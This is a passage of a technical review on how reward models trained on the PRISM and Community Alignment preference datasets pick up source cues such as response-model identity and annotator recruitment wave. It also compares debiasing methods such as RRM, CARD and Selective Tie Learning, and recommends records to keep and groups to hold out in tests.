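The reward models were trained on three passes through their data, although they did best on new data after one. With the two extra passes, their accuracy on new data fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. Verhoeven and colleagues chose the longer training to study memorisation, so a developer who stopped earlier would probably see less of it.

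To find out which pairs the reward models handled well, they described each pair by 84 automatically scored features, such as length and politeness, plus the information in the datasets. They then trained a small network to predict the reward models' performance from these features and used SHAP, a standard method, to divide each prediction among them. The table gives the average size of the contribution from each of four groups of features.

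| Feature group | PRISM, in training | PRISM, held out | Community Alignment, in training | Community Alignment, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response models | 0.47 | 0.44 | One model only | One model only |
| Strength of the preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Annotator's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

### Response models in PRISM

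The identity of the response models had the most influence in PRISM, both on pairs the reward models had trained on and on held-out pairs. The reward models tended to give high scores to the response models that people rated highly. When a person preferred a response from a less popular model, the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs but only moderately worse on training pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues infer that reward models associate each response model's style with its popularity, then memorise the exceptions.

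This resembles source confounding, with a response model's win rate in place of a hospital's disease rate. The confounding would do harm if the win rates changed, and Kirk and colleagues found that they vary a good deal. Zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where participants could discuss anything. Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena.

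However, some response models are popular because they write better responses, so a reward model that judged quality perfectly and ignored style would also favour them. Pairs in which one model wrote both responses are a better test, because favouring popular models can't help there. The reward models did worse on these pairs, but in PRISM they all come from later turns, while comparisons between models all come from the first turn. Same-model pairs may also be harder, since Kirk and colleagues found that two replies from the same model were more alike and got closer ratings.

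A second measure also gives a weaker result. On its own, the response models' identity explained 27% of the variation in performance on training pairs and 12% on held-out pairs. It explained only 2% of the variation in memorisation, while preference strength explained 21%. The evidence that reward models use the response model's identity is therefore stronger than the evidence that they memorise exceptions to it.

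A simple baseline would make the results easier to interpret. A developer could score each response model by its wins, then predict that the response from the higher-scoring model wins. Zech and colleagues learned a lot from a similar baseline that ranked patients by hospital alone. Verhoeven and colleagues do not report one, but suppose it were right for 65% of the pairs that compare two models. Up to a third of PRISM's pairs involve only one model, and the baseline would get half of those right by guessing, so its overall accuracy would be about 60%, compared with 63% for the trained reward models.

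### The second wave in Community Alignment

In Community Alignment, the annotator's background had the most influence on held-out pairs, mainly because the reward models did much worse on unseen annotators with at most a secondary education. The models were never given anyone's education level, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. The clearest difference was that nearly all of these annotators were recruited in a second wave, which was meant to bring in more people with less education.

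| Share of annotators | At most secondary education | More education |
|---|---|---|
| First wave | 2% | 85% |
| Second wave | 13% | 1% |

Verhoeven and colleagues therefore suspect that the reward models learned patterns created by how the dataset was collected. But the data can hardly separate the effect of wave from that of education, because the percentages correspond to only about 15 people with at most a secondary education in the first wave and about 8 people with more education in the second. Pay is another possible explanation, because Zhang and colleagues set hourly rates between $28 and $90 according to education and country.

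The data split also makes a wave shortcut less likely. Verhoeven and colleagues held out about a fifth of the annotators at a time, so most of the second wave usually remained in training. If the reward model had learned to recognise the second wave and predict its preferences, that should have helped it with held-out members of that wave, but it did badly on them.

A difference in standards between the waves would explain this better. If second-wave annotators judged responses differently but their conversations didn't reveal which wave they were in, a reward model would mostly learn the first wave's standard, since 87% of annotators were in that wave. It could fit the second wave's choices only by memorising them. Less consistent choices in the second wave would have the same effect. Training a classifier to predict the wave from the text would help distinguish these explanations from source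 confounding.

The design cannot show what caused either result. SHAP describes the network that predicted the reward models' performance, and that network explained only 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment. Repeating the PRISM analysis with a reward model three times as large gave a similar ranking of features, so the pattern is probably not specific to one small model. A causal test would vary the response models' win rates in training while keeping the amount of data fixed, as Zech and colleagues did with pneumonia rates.

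### Re-pairing responses across prompts

Researchers have proposed several ways to make reward models rely less on unwanted features. In an early one, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, separated two influences on a person's choice: how well a response answers the prompt, and features such as length or bold text that would be there whatever the prompt was. Ordinary preference pairs cannot always separate the two, because both responses were written for the prompt. Their method, called RRM for "robust reward model", therefore mixes responses from different prompts:

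1. For each prompt, take its own two responses and borrow the two responses to each of two other prompts, chosen at random.
2. Pair each of the prompt's own responses with each borrowed one, and label the prompt's own response the winner. This gives eight new pairs.
3. Pair the borrowed responses with each other, and label every pair a tie. This gives six more.
4. Train on the original and new pairs together.

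Each of vendor A's original pairs had one bulleted and one plain response, and the bulleted one won 80% of the time. Of the 14 new pairs for each prompt, eight on average also have exactly one bulleted response, which wins two, loses two and ties four. If a tie counts as half a win, the bulleted response now wins (0.8 + 2 + 2) / 9 = 53% of the time across the original pair and these eight, and the weight on bullets falls from 1.39 to 0.13.

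The real effect may be smaller, because a reward model can learn to reject off-topic responses without changing how it scores bullets. Liu and colleagues also discarded many of the new pairs that an ordinary reward model already got right. If bullets do improve answers to coding questions, re-pairing weakens that preference as much as it weakens a preference peculiar to one vendor.

In a test on 700,000 pairs from eight public datasets, RRM raised the average score on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%, although the reasoning score fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Another test added a stock opening phrase to 10% of the preferred responses in the training data. When reward models were then used to select the best of several responses, the one trained with RRM chose fewer that began with the phrase.

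### Newer corrections

Where RRM relies on mismatched pairs, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, measure how closely a response relates to its prompt. They train a decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response. A small error suggests that the response is on topic. They then add the error to the usual Bradley-Terry loss for each pair:

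loss = −ln σ((chosen score − rejected score) + k × (chosen error − rejected error))

If the chosen response has the smaller error, the second term is negative, so the reward model has to put a larger gap between the two scores. The setting k controls how much larger. The method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. It has trouble with refusals, which often look off-topic even when they are the right answer, so Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term when the chosen response's error is much larger than the rejected one's.

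In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) present CARD, a method that uses a label for the unwanted feature. CARD splits the information in a text into a part that varies with the label and a part that is independent of it, then trains the reward model only on the second part. In one test, they added "Yes, you are right" mostly to preferred responses, then changed how often the phrase appeared in the better answer. CARD's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model.

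A developer could use the response model's identity as CARD's label, but this might remove too much. If some response models write better responses than others, the label is related to quality, so CARD would discard information about quality along with style. Ng and colleagues also prove that a second version could work without the label by keeping only the features that influence every annotator. That version would need a record of who made each judgement, and it could not remove a bias that all the annotators share, such as a preference for long answers.

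Collecting more data of the same kind will not solve the problem. An unwanted feature can predict the winner directly or correlate with something that does, and a larger sample preserves both relationships, as Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning*. They add pairs of equally good responses that differ only in the unwanted feature, and label each response the winner half the time.

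These ties correct a model more strongly when it scores the two responses further apart. If the scores differ by m, the correction is proportional to tanh(m/2), which is zero when the scores are equal and about three times as large for a difference of 1.39 as for 0.41. Choosing ties with large differences reduced reliance on the unwanted feature about as much as using a larger number of randomly chosen ties. To create the ties, however, a developer must change the unwanted feature without changing the response's quality, which is easy for a stock phrase but much harder for a response model's whole style.

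| Method | Extra information needed | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | None | RewardBench and a planted phrase |
| Lu and colleagues' decoder | None | RewardBench and responses rewritten in another style |
| CARD | A label for the unwanted feature | Planted agreement with the user, and a changed link between topic and label |
| Selective Tie Learning | A way to change only the unwanted feature | Reliance on the unwanted feature in simple models and language models |

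Unlike separate heads and adversarial training, none of the four methods needs source labels, although CARD could use them. None of their tests holds out a vendor, a recruitment wave or a response model. A higher score on RewardBench can't show whether a reward model has stopped using cues to the source. DIAL comes closest to passing a held-out test, but its training had already included unlabelled text in the test languages.

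### When one correction creates another bias

Correcting a response model's style one feature at a time may only shift the problem. The length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested, for example, made chatbots overconfident. The strongest penalty cut accuracy on open-ended factual questions from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the damage.

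Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined a published correction for length bias. When they pooled responses to all prompts, the correction reduced the average correlation between score and length across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the five models gave shorter responses higher scores after the correction, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before. The pooled correlation was misleading, as the pooled AUC was for hospitals.

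They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating or strengthening another. A response model's style includes many features, including length, formatting and how often it refuses. After a correction for one feature, a reward model might still identify the response model from the others, much as Zech's network could identify a hospital from many different parts of an X-ray. Nobody seems to have tested this for reward models.

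### What to record and what to hold out

Developers can run most of the missing tests if they keep the right records. Each response needs the model's name and version and the instructions it received. In Community Alignment, this would include whether a first-turn response was Llama's default reply. Each judgement needs codes for the annotator, vendor, recruitment wave and guideline version, plus the turn number and whether the annotator wrote the prompt. Codes can replace names, but Kirk and colleagues warn that privacy risks remain, especially when people discuss sensitive subjects.

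Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out groups of users or response models. To hold out a response model in PRISM, a developer has to remove every pair that includes one of its responses, whether that response won or lost. Later turns include the earlier conversation, so the developer also has to remove any conversation that contains the model's writing. Closely related versions of a model should be held out together, for the same reason that Fomin held out related prompt datasets together. With 21 models in the pool, leaving out one removes only about a tenth of the first-turn pairs. The developer should then compare the results with those of a reward model trained on the same amount of data, including the held-out model's responses.

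The most informative way to compare recruitment waves is to test two reward models on the same group of second-wave annotators. One model trains only on first-wave annotators, and the other trains on an equally large mixture of first-wave annotators and other second-wave annotators. If the model trained on the mixture does much better, the second wave has shared preferences that a reward model can learn. If both models do badly, the second wave's choices may be inconsistent, or may follow standards that can't be inferred from the text.

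If people from both waves judged some of the same responses, that would help separate those two explanations, as it does for annotator pools. Community Alignment already has 2,582 prompts with judgements from at least ten people each, and these could be used for this if enough of them were judged by people from both waves. In future collections, developers could recruit people of every education level in each wave, so that education no longer coincides with recruitment wave.

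Community Alignment's responses all come from Llama, so a reward model trained on it learns only how people judge Llama's responses. Careful splitting cannot fix this. A developer who plans to score another chatbot's responses needs some human comparisons of those responses for testing. Lamparth and colleagues recommend also using the reward model to train, or select responses from, at least two chatbots of different origins, since the same correction can help one and harm another.
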